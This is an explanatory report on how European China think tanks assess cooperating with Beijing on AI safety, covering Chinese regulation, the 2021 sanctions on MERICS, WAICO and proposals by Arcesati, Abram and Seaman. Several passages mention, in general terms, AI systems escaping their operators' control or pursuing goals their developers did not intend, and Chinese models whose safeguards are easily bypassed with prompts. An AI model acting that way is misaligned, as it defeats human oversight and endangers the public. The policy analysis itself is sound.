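# What European China experts argue about cooperating with China on AI

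## Who the European China experts are and what they disagree about

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. European governments use and regulate these models, and they turn to a fairly small group of think tanks for advice on the Chinese ones. The best known are the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin and the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), which has offices in several capitals. Their analysts disagree about how far Europe should work with Beijing on AI.

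Some of the disagreement comes from the word "cooperation". Cooperation on AI safety means joint work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of human control, such as comparing test methods or agreeing whom to call in an emergency. Most European writing on Chinese AI is instead about competition over chips and customers, and about which dependencies Beijing or Washington could exploit. An analyst can be hawkish about chips and still want Chinese and European scientists to share what they learn from safety tests.

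### The institutes and their money

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 and is still its sole shareholder, according to MERICS's *Governance* page. With about 20 full-time researchers, MERICS is the largest European institute devoted only to contemporary China, according to its profile in di Carlo (2025), *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV*, the Brussels-based European Policy Centre's compendium of papers by European and Chinese institutes.

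MERICS had a budget of just under €4 million in 2024. Its *Transparency* page attributes 52.6 percent of that to Stiftung Mercator. The German government decided that year to add €500,000 annually, and France and Japan support the research through a "strategic partnership". Project money came from the European Commission, several German ministries and the British department for science and technology, among others. Fees from 56 member organisations, 24 of them private, brought in about €240,000. MERICS states that clients, partners and members have no influence on its results, but the head of the German Foreign Office's Asia-Pacific division sits on its advisory board.

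Two MERICS analysts write the most about Chinese AI. Rebecca Arcesati, in the Brussels office, is lead analyst for science, technology and innovation. Wendy Chang follows industrial policy and computing power. In March 2026 she commented on Beijing's decision to accept Nvidia's H200 chips while still pursuing self-reliance (listed on MERICS's *Trade and Investment* page). Grzegorz Stec, who heads the Brussels office, covers EU–China relations as a whole.

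ECFR has a much wider remit. ECFR (2025) says it conducts independent research on European foreign and security policy and provides a meeting place for decision-makers. The *ECFR* entry at the Charity Commission, the British regulator, puts its 2023 income at £6.6 million and notes that, despite its name, it has no connection to the EU's institutions. However, ECFR's *Our funding* page lists the European Commission as a donor, along with more than a dozen European foreign and defence ministries, Japan's foreign ministry, the Open Society Foundations and companies such as Nokia and Mercedes-Benz. Stiftung Mercator funds both institutes, but they do not share a position, and ECFR's *Imprint* states that even its own publications represent their authors' views rather than a collective one.

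Janka Oertel is the ECFR author cited most readily in European debates on Chinese technology. She led the Asia programme for almost six years, until late 2025, and is now a distinguished policy fellow working on competitiveness and clean technology, according to her biography on ECFR's page *The end of Germany's China illusion with Janka Oertel*.

Eight other institutes supply parts of the argument:

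- IFRI, the French Institute of International Relations in Paris, is a general foreign-policy institute with a centre for Asian studies.
- FRS, the Foundation for Strategic Research, also in Paris, works mainly on defence and security.
- CEIAS, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies in Bratislava, follows China's dealings with Central Europe.
- CHOICE, short for China Observers in Central and Eastern Europe, is a platform where analysts from that region publish articles, papers and podcasts.
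- Clingendael, the Netherlands Institute of International Relations, combines research with training for diplomats and officials.
- CER, the Centre for European Reform, began in London and writes on EU policy.
- EUISS, the EU Institute for Security Studies, is an agency of the EU itself.
- cep, the Centre for European Policy in Freiburg, assesses EU legislation from a market-liberal angle.

The field is small. MERICS's *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (2026), which compares eleven countries, counts Prague as a hub because it has twelve China-focused think-tank experts. Only Germany and Sweden have more. Several of the institutes also write together in the European Think-tank Network on China, which published *Fragmented Europe* (Bartsch and Wessling, eds., June 2026), a report on China as a technology power.

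These institutes have published very little on AI safety cooperation with China. MERICS's main contribution is a five-page paper by Arcesati in di Carlo's compendium. It appears to be the only paper from any of the institutes with safety cooperation as its main subject. Chang's work concerns chips, industrial policy and the spread of AI through the Chinese economy. The publications ECFR lists for Oertel deal with trade, supply chains, green technology and coercion, though one ECFR collection, *The Idea of China*, covers Chinese thinking about AI among other topics. At the other eight institutes, safety cooperation seems to come up mostly in passing, in work on security, regulation or industrial rivalry. The case for working with China on safety therefore relies heavily on one author, while the case for distance draws on a much larger body of work, most of which was not written with safety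 in mind.

### China's sanctions on MERICS

On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Beijing responded the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans and four institutions, including MERICS. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), barred the listed individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted business with China for them and for associated institutions. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations. In effect, the sanctions also kept out the staff of listed institutes, though the announcement does not explicitly ban them. In Table.Media's *Mikko Huotari* (2023), MERICS's director said he could not foresee when his staff would be able to travel to China again.

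Beijing has since relaxed the sanctions unevenly. The European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* records that Beijing lifted them for the Parliament's members and committees at the end of April 2025. MERICS stayed on the list at that point, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). In July 2025 Beijing lifted the sanctions on a former member of the Parliament, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM confirms restriction removal on former EU lawmaker Reinhard Buetikofer* (2025). The same month it eased the sanctions on MERICS at least in part, and Huotari travelled to China. It is not clear whether the easing covers every analyst, or whether Beijing has formally removed the institute from the list. Some of the people sanctioned in 2021 are still listed. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, a Dutch member of parliament when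 China sanctioned him, was trade minister by March 2026 and was preparing to lead a delegation to China while still under sanctions, according to Dutch News' *Dutch minister to lead trade mission to China despite sanctions* (2026).

For about four years, the largest European institute on China had to study the country from outside. Much of the important material on AI is public, such as laws, standards, speeches and company releases. But it is harder to judge from documents alone how seriously Chinese officials take their own safety language, and the loss of access probably hurt that work most. Even lifting all the sanctions would not guarantee access. In Quartz's *Sanctions on EU academics point to worsening relations with China*, the China scholar Steve Tsang dismissed much of the affair as "gesture politics", since Beijing can refuse any researcher a visa without a sanctions list. The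 Latvian scholar Una Aleksandra Bērziņa-Čerenkova drew a gloomier lesson in the same article, that access is a privilege China can withdraw from its critics.

Travel was never the only means of contact. MERICS and the China Institute of International Studies both belong to the core group of the EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges, the EU-funded project behind di Carlo's compendium. The institute is the think tank of China's foreign ministry, which announced the sanctions.

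### Partner, competitor, systemic rival

Since 2019 the EU has described China as a partner for cooperation, an economic competitor and a "systemic rival" that promotes a different model of government. The three labels were meant to let Brussels choose its approach by topic, with climate talks under one label and industrial subsidies under another. Beijing dislikes the formula. *China in Europe* (2026), from the American Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told European audiences in February 2026 that the two sides are "partners, not rivals".

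AI does not fit neatly into one of the three. European and Chinese interests overlap on some risks. Neither side's leaders want a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with a model's help, or an AI system to escape its operators' control. Arcesati also points out that both sides worry about jobs, in China's case amid high youth unemployment.

As a competitor in AI, China is ahead of Europe. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, an open-weight model, meaning that its trained parameters are published and anyone can download, run and adapt it. European firms have attracted far less attention. Beijing is also pushing AI into every sector of the economy through its "AI+" initiative.

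The rivalry is about political uses of AI. Chinese rules require AI services to respect state censorship, and Chinese companies have built recognition systems that single out Uyghurs. In *Anti-scale regulations*, Gómez-Hernández and García García write that Chinese firms also export smart-city and public-security systems through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. They argue that these exports spread Chinese preferences about data and state power. They see the contest moving into the United Nations and other forums, where each side wants its own rules to become the norm.

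One product can raise all three issues. A downloadable Chinese model may be a cheap tool for a European start-up and a threat to a European developer. It may have built-in censorship, and regulators in both Europe and China worry about its safety flaws. Many AI systems are also dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses, so an army could learn something even from a shared safety test. The three-part formula describes China as all of these things, but it doesn't set priorities for when they conflict, and much of the experts' disagreement is about which should come first.

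### Regulating other countries' models

Europe has some AI developers of its own, but Arcesati observes that EU public institutions are mostly left to regulate American and Chinese systems used in Europe. Their main instrument is the EU AI Act. The Act has a category for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on the most powerful of them because they pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

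Security testers found that DeepSeek's R1 handled sensitive data insecurely and that attackers could easily manipulate it, but Arcesati notes that the model fell below the EU AI Act's size threshold. The Act gives regulators some flexibility to deal with such models, but she thought the European AI Office, which would have to use it, did not yet have the staff or money to do what Britain's AI Security Institute does. She also thinks the EU focuses too much on data protection, which was the Italian regulator's reason for blocking DeepSeek's app in early 2025.

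Europe's claim to influence has long rested on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels Effect, in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules because the EU market is too big to ignore. Gómez-Hernández and García García think this influence is at risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's main "high-risk" obligations to December 2027 and to loosen some data rules, so that European firms could catch up. Supporters called the proposal realistic, but if Europe weakens its rules to compete, it has less to offer in any negotiation about rules with Beijing or Washington.

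### Official contact on AI so far

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only non-officials. The EU and China have had little Track 1 contact on AI.

The first High-Level Digital Dialogue between the EU and China, in 2020, was fairly warm. China promised a favourable environment for competition and better protection of intellectual property, though Gómez-Hernández and García García doubt that it kept the promise. By the second dialogue, in 2023, ChatGPT had appeared and the tone had changed. The EU stressed ethical use of AI "in full respect of universal human rights", which both researchers take as a reference to China's own record.

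China and the EU also met at the larger summits. In November 2023, China, the Commission and six EU countries attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. All of them endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2025, China and the EU both signed the closing statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. That statement focused more on innovation and sustainability than on danger. Chinese institutions also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. France's AI envoy attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, and in July 2026 China founded its own intergovernmental body there, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

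None of this amounts to a bilateral channel on AI safety. The Commission has preferred to work with democracies and has presented that work as an answer to authoritarian uses of AI. Arcesati thinks this preference has become something like a taboo, partly out of ignorance. She writes that misconceptions about Chinese surveillance helped produce the AI Act's ban on social scoring, and that a justified rejection of abuses then became a barrier to almost any engagement. China also limits engagement by tightly controlling its scientists' contacts abroad. Britain, which is outside the EU, has talked with China much more than the EU has.

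### Engage, hedge or align

The experts disagree about which of three courses Europe should take. It can engage with China, which on AI safety usually means narrow talks on shared dangers. It can hedge, keeping working relations with both China and the US while reducing its dependence on each, so that neither can dictate terms. Or it can align with Washington, for instance by joining American export controls or Pax Silica, the US-led framework of December 2025 for securing supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. De-risking, the EU's policy of cutting risky dependence on China without cutting economic ties, is compatible with any of the three, which is one reason everyone claims to support it.

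Events keep changing the debate. After Donald Trump's tariffs in the spring of 2025, Brussels softened its language and tried more outreach to Beijing; Stec said on the MERICS podcast that the year had come full circle. Chinese controls on rare-earth exports and American designs on Greenland then left Europe "between a rock and a hard place", in the words of the introduction to MERICS's *EU-China relations in 2026, with Grzegorz Stec*. Chinese commentators saw the Greenland dispute as an opening, but Stec (2026), in *China sees EU-US rift as an opening for EU re-engagement*, warns that Beijing wants to re-engage on its own terms. By October the mood in Europe had hardened. Germany and France wanted the Commission to be able to shut trading partners out of the single market, the "kill-switch" in the title of CHOICE's *The EU's Chinese October* (2026).

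Few of the experts fit a single camp. Arcesati wants the EU to politically back exchanges between scientists, but in the same paper cites the leakage of know-how to the Chinese military as a reason to keep them narrow. The articles on Oertel's ECFR page call for a united front against Chinese coercion, but also for coalitions of like-minded countries that protect their members from American unpredictability. Gómez-Hernández and García García can imagine the Commission using China as leverage to pursue European autonomy. But they are almost certain that if the world's AI split into two blocs, Europe would end up in the American one and have to fight for a say in its rules.

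## How they read Beijing's AI rules and safety moves

Any case for talking to Beijing about AI safety depends on Chinese officials taking the subject seriously. The European experts look for evidence in the rules for Chinese companies, in what Party leaders say about AI, and in the organisations those leaders set up. What the leaders say has changed faster than the rules have.

### Many narrow rules

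China has no general AI law. Arcesati, in her paper for di Carlo's compendium, calls its approach "vertical" because the government writes separate rules for separate kinds of product. One set covers recommender systems, which choose the video or product a user sees next, and another covers AI-generated content. A company must complete a filing and certification scheme before it offers an algorithm or model to the public. The scheme doesn't cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own use. This leaves a safety gap, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

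Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls China's targeted AI rules "small-incision" rules, which rest on older laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Technical standards supply much of the detail. An expert committee usually publishes a voluntary standard first, and the government can later make parts of it binding. By August 2026 China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), though the total doesn't show how many are binding.

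The EU, by contrast, has a single "horizontal" law, the AI Act, which covers all sectors and leaves room to add detail later. It relies on conformity assessments, which check that a product meets the law's requirements. The two systems are closer in practice, because the EU also needs technical standards to make much of the Act workable and is phasing it in slowly. The Indonesian analyst Ronny Sasmita notes in China Observers' *China-US Algorithmic Cold War and Europe's Strategic Dilemma* that transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, while some high-risk rules have been delayed into 2027 and 2028.

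Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws. A contributor to *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a ChinaFile exchange from June 2026, compares them. Under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft, a company that retaliates against an employee for reporting safety concerns would face a penalty of at least twelve months' wages. That protection is broader than the EU's, which covers reports of specific breaches of the AI Act. None of the drafts has official status, but China's 2021 privacy law partly resembled a draft that scholars wrote in 2019. Arcesati thinks regulators can still compare notes on particular problems despite the different legal forms.

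### Concerns beyond censorship

The Chinese party-state has long prioritized controlling information, and its rules on recommender systems and generated content reflect this. But the recommender rules are also meant to stop platforms from misusing algorithms to schedule gig workers' shifts.

Arcesati argues that the Party may now be broadening its view of AI's dangers. At the Third Plenum in 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI, and the official summary stressed the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. It was the Politburo's first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

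MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, published in July 2025, focuses instead on Xi Jinping's call at the same session for an "independent and controllable" AI industry, from hardware to software. In Arcesati's quotation, "controllable" means that people can control the AI system, while in the slogan MERICS quotes, it means that China controls the supply chain, so that no foreign government can cut it off. Xi seems to have meant both, but a European who searches Chinese speeches for safety vocabulary can easily mistake the supply-chain meaning for the safety one.

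Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding text that China's most influential AI standards committee released in September 2025, is more specific. Its list of risks includes job losses and "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to missiles and weapons of mass destruction, which means dangerous know-how reaching the wrong people. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the American think tank Carnegie, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also find growing concern about AI systems escaping their operators' control. They describe the Party's focus on information content as "unwavering", so the new concerns have not displaced censorship.

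CnAISDA is harder to interpret. Arcesati took its launch in Paris as a sign that China wanted to join global discussions of AI safety, which seems right as far as it goes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the body, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. It finds a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. CnAISDA's listed phone number and address are both at Tsinghua University. Unlike Britain's institute, it showed few signs of testing frontier models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory run their own tests. Its Chinese name is more modest than the English one, putting development before safety and calling the body a research network. Singer and colleagues think the experts involved,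 including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mostly because it wanted a part in the international talks.

Arcesati herself gives two reasons for doubt. Chinese scientists do research on safety and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), but none of this work had led to binding standards by December 2025. And the AI+ initiative has raised Beijing's tolerance for risk, particularly since DeepSeek's success. Another reason for doubt is a report from a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in AI Safety in China. The think tank's researchers acknowledged that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term.

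### What became binding in 2026

If the Party's worries really are widening, binding rules should follow. In 2026 some did.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January and includes a new article on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment affirms state support for AI development. On safety it is mostly a statement of intent, since Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI* finds that it contains no detailed policies or means of implementation.

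The rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, have more force. They took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in interim measures for the administration of humanised interactive services*. According to the European-Chinese law hub at the University of Cologne, providers have to remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, warn those who seem to be growing dependent, and let people leave without coaxing them to stay. They also need a security assessment when they launch a service, make major technical changes, or pass one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The final version dropped or softened several requirements but banned virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

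In May the government also published a blueprint for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the blueprint calls for mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, and self-regulation in low-risk ones. The blueprint also aims for 70 percent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027.

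The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees the year's measures on ethics, agents and companions as filling gaps left by earlier rules on content, algorithms and data. That supports Arcesati's view that the concerns are widening. But the strictest new duties protect individual users from dependence and manipulation. None appears to require developers to test before release whether a frontier model would help with biological weapons or try to evade its operators. Enforcement also has a familiar focus. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), the authorities stepped it up in 2026, mainly because of new sector-specific rules and the duty to label AI-generated content.

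Beijing still seems to rely on voluntary documents to address catastrophic risk. The standards committee released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports updated risk categories and countermeasures, meant to build consensus on AI safety, and mentions no new legal duties. Earlier that month, Wagner and Lindblad reported in Concordia AI's newsletter that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. A regulator's warning carries more weight than an entry on an expert committee's list, and it may be a step towards binding rules. But Arcesati's point about the missing standards still largely holds a year after her paper.

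### Adoption and self-reliance

The Chinese government worries about losing control of AI but leaves that risk to voluntary standards. A common explanation among the European authors is that Beijing gives priority to spreading AI through the economy and ending its dependence on foreign technology.

The MERICS report on self-reliance examines state support for AI, which is heaviest for chips. The government's main chip fund had 139 billion yuan in its first phase and 204 billion in its second, and a third phase of 340 billion was announced in 2024. Model developers get much less direct help, mostly local vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs. By July 2025 the results were mixed. Nvidia had sold more than a million H20 chips in China in 2024, compared with Huawei's 200,000 AI chips, and DeepSeek had found Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training.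 The spending shows how much Beijing wants independence from American suppliers. It is weaker evidence about whether Beijing is pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because a country racing to build that would also need chips more than anything else.

Chang called the AI+ drive "a wake-up call for Europe" in the title of her October 2025 article, which Arcesati cites. Marielle Düh's *Beyond the Race*, published in Green European Journal in November 2026, argues at more length that Beijing puts adoption first. Düh draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory that a general-purpose technology brings most power to the country that spreads it most widely, whoever invented it, as Britain did with steam and the United States with electricity. She thinks China follows the same logic by pushing AI into traditional industries, building up domestic suppliers, favouring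 open-weight models, and offering training and cooperation to countries in the Global South. She also notes that China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, only once, as one field to explore among others.

A single mention in a plan is weak evidence, because governments don't always publish what they care about most. Düh accepts that the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both say they are aiming for AGI, and she cites estimates that Chinese laboratories are only three to six months behind American ones. A contributor to the ChinaFile exchange doubts that Chinese laboratories are taking a different path from American ones. The contributor says they take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley, and that they all started to focus on coding when the American developer Anthropic treated it as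 the key to AI that improves itself.

Still, Düh's reading fits the 2026 rules fairly well. The rules are strict about services that reach millions of people and lenient about what happens inside a laboratory, and the agent blueprint combines safeguards with an adoption target. The implications for safety are less clear. If Beijing isn't racing for superintelligence, it has less reason to cut corners in developing it, but also less reason to work on controlling it. The laboratories could also build superintelligence without the Party having planned for it.

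### The reaction to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. It gave a limited version to selected organisations for defensive work. Two months later, Arcesati wrote in ChinaFile that Chinese officials had asked for access and did not get it. Beijing said little in public, but she thinks the prospect of an attack with such a tool is likely to worry the leadership deeply.

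China's cybersecurity contractors were more open, acknowledging that nobody can patch every flaw and that they had nothing like Mythos to respond in kind to an AI-driven attack. Companies such as 360 Security Technology were already exploring how to use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, expected agents and computing power to decide who wins in both attack and defence.

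This is some of the best evidence on how seriously China takes dangerous AI, because the danger was concrete and the reaction unplanned. The alarm seems to have been real, and it encouraged both cooperation and competition. Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May to resume government talks on AI, while Chinese companies felt a new urgency to build their own offensive tools. Arcesati thinks the possible damage should force the two governments to find some common ground, but she is unsure the talks will produce even basic safeguards.

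Europe had trouble getting access too. The EU's cybersecurity agency received no invitation to use Mythos until shortly before Arcesati wrote.

### WAICO and three readings of it

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries.

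Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The three listed under Europe are Serbia, Belarus and Georgia. None of the 37 is in the EU, but Serbia is a candidate to join. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's population, which seems high for a group without India.

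By November the total was 38, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a Xinhua report on China's ratification of the agreement. China was the first country to ratify, and its foreign ministry still spoke of preparing the organisation and getting it running, so any judgement of WAICO is largely a forecast. A council is meant to take decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, and non-members can become observers. SESEC lists three priorities: building AI skills and access in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's role.

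CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published in August, collects several experts' views on whose interests the organisation (WAICO) serves. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, sees it as a parallel institution led by Beijing. He expects it to make "cyber sovereignty" seem normal, by which he means state control of information without the limits of human rights law. WAICO could do this without replacing existing bodies, by training officials and building networks. Its members could then promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums.

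If Caster is right, WAICO members should start to echo Chinese positions at the UN and in standards bodies, but it is too early to check their voting records for this. He also told Europeans to watch which states follow Serbia, and Georgia's accession is an example. Sasmita, however, argues in his China Observers article that many members probably want technology and investment more than they want to side with Beijing. Indonesia joined while keeping major technology deals with American companies. Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

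Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks it may be a mistake to start from norms. WAICO seems to her mostly to combine things that China already does with individual countries, and she finds its vagueness typical of recent Chinese initiatives. Xi has promised training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather-warning system. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Washington's unpredictability helps them spread, since its rules on foreign access to American models keep changing.

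On her account, WAICO will produce courses and projects, many of them continuations of old ones, and few rules. The foreign ministry's November statement promised to focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, which fits her account well. It also fits Caster's, because he expects the training itself to spread Chinese practice. Choosing between the two accounts would require knowing what the courses teach and whether officials bring home censorship rules or weather software.

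Blablová also thinks WAICO could benefit everyone by encouraging rigorous safety testing. Some leading Chinese models have safeguards that are easier to bypass with prompts than those of Western models, and more countries are using them. So far this is the least supported part of her argument. The agreement's aims include safe AI, but testing isn't among the priorities that SESEC lists.

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, focuses more on the business of AI than on WAICO itself. She thinks China wants to make open-weight models the global default, undercutting American companies that charge high prices for closed ones. WAICO helps present those models as a public good. But she argues that companies can't charge much for models anyone can download. Chinese companies also compete so fiercely on price that they may have excellent technology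 but lack the money to keep competing.

If her reading is right, Chinese models should be widely adopted but earn poor profits. Düh counts Chinese open-weight models among the most downloaded in the world, and García Herrero points to falling technology shares as a sign of poor profits. If the losses become serious, Chinese laboratories will probably stop releasing their best models openly eventually. MERICS found in 2025 that many companies released slightly older models and kept their most advanced commercial ones closed. But in late September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter still described China as open-sourcing its best models, so the laboratories haven't stopped yet. If they do, WAICO will have a problem, because cheap and capable models are a large part of what China can offer the organization's members.

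## The case for limited cooperation on AI safety

Chinese officials seem to share some European worries about AI, although they leave the worst dangers to voluntary standards. Arcesati thinks these shared worries are enough to start talks. Her December 2025 paper in di Carlo's compendium makes the fullest European case for working with China on AI safety. She proposes that experts discuss a short list of topics with their governments' approval, and does not ask for a treaty or a common regulator.

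### Arcesati's proposal

Arcesati argues that no country can manage the risks of frontier AI alone. She writes that neither the EU nor China has the means to deal with a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. European law focuses on applications and mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. Competition between the United States and China makes the problem worse by rewarding speed. Arcesati compares the situation to a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the others. No government will hold back unless it believes its rival is holding back too, and each may misread what the other is building.

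She considers major EU–China agreements on AI out of reach, although a formal agreement would be the obvious answer. The American experience is not encouraging. Talks with Beijing under Joe Biden were short-lived, and in September 2026 the two governments were still only seeking an "AI dialogue", according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Brussels and Beijing can create official channels when both feel the need. Ng's *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they agreed on a consultation mechanism for trade and investment with four working groups, but AI safety has not yet caused either side as much trouble as trade has.

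Experts still meet. Arcesati points to two series of Track 2 talks that include Europeans: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a dialogue between Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The more recent *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international document on AI safety research from Singapore AISI, lists someone from the EU AI Office alongside staff of the Shanghai AI Lab and of CAICT, a Chinese government research institute.

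Arcesati's first recommendation is for European leaders to openly back such exchanges. Doing so would take almost no effort, and without it she expects the taboo on AI contacts with China to keep constraining the discussions.

She also wants Europe to invest in people who understand Chinese AI. The AI Office and its national counterparts should study advanced Chinese models, talk to companies such as DeepSeek, and follow Chinese rule-making as closely as the British government does. Europe can do most of this without Beijing's permission, since its testers can run open-weight models themselves. The proposal should therefore appeal even to Europeans who would rather not talk to China, because they too need to know what a Chinese model can do before deciding whether to restrict it.

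Finally, she names themes that the two sides could discuss without giving away sensitive technology:

- agreements on preparing for emergencies
- funding for research on safety and on verification, meaning ways to check what another country or company is doing with AI
- frameworks for testing and evaluating models
- measures against proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities
- information about particular risks and good ways to assess them

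She took the list from proposals for US–China and UK–China talks, including *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). The list may not transfer perfectly to the EU, because the United States has the leading laboratories and Britain has a well-equipped testing institute. The EU has fewer secrets to lose, but Chinese experts also have less to gain from talking to it.

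Arcesati sees little room for cooperation against AI-assisted cyberattacks. China is a major source of attacks on Europe, several EU governments have blamed Beijing for specific ones, and hackers based in China have tried to exploit American models such as Google's Gemini. She thinks Europeans can do little more than raise their concerns with the Chinese side, both about cyberattacks and about influence operations that use AI-generated content.

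She makes an exception for cooperation against terrorists and other non-state groups that might use AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction, since even systemic rivals want to stop them. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of a Track 2 dialogue that began in 2019 discuss whether their countries could coordinate against such misuse.

### Regulation, standards and military AI

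Tom Abram, a research fellow at FRS in Paris, would go further. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview with the Stockholm institute ISDP, he proposes making AI governance a regular field of cooperation, as climate policy has been. The EU and China both regulate AI more actively than most governments, and Beijing has shown interest in the AI Act.

Abram thinks Europe could also learn from China. Chinese rules require companies to label most AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Europe's transparency duties took effect only in August 2026, so Chinese regulators should know more about which labels work.

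His other example is China's register of algorithms and models. The Cyberspace Administration keeps four lists, sorted by what the systems do, and pays most attention to systems capable of "shaping public opinion" or "mobilizing society". Abram accepts that Europe could not copy the register as it stands, since its criteria reflect the Party's wish to control information. But a regulator with different concerns could still use a register to find out which models people are using, and for what.

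Abram and Arcesati disagree about whether cyberattacks and misinformation are good reasons to cooperate. Abram counts them among the best, because they cross borders. Arcesati thinks cooperation can achieve little when the Chinese government may be behind the attack. Both can be right, depending on the attacker. At a meeting in Hangzhou in September 2026 between the EU's Economic and Social Committee and its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese adviser Miao Wei called for joint law enforcement against cross-border crime involving AI (王, *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung*, 2026). That could work against fraud gangs, but it is hard to see it working against hackers whom a European government has linked to the Chinese state.

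Abram acknowledges several obstacles: many Europeans associate Chinese AI with surveillance, companies on both sides are competitors, and some European governments doubt that AI needs much regulation. He also sees a deeper difference in that European law mainly protects citizens from abuse by the state, while Chinese law gives the state power to protect the social order from everyone else. Regulators might therefore agree on a tool such as video labels, which can help viewers judge a video and censors trace it, but want it for opposite reasons.

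John Seaman of Ifri would start with technical standards, which define terms, describe how systems fit together, and set requirements for security or ethics. In *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, from October 2024, he argues that Europe and China need some common standards to cooperate on safety, and that without them their industries may slowly diverge. He wants both sides to state clearly when foreign companies may help write domestic standards, and to take international work to established bodies such as ISO and IEC. His other two proposals are defensive. He wants the EU to coordinate more closely with the United States and to strengthen the rules that protect standard-setting from "malign influence". Abram mentions a practical advantage of working through standards bodies, which are among the last multilateral forums where Washington is still active.

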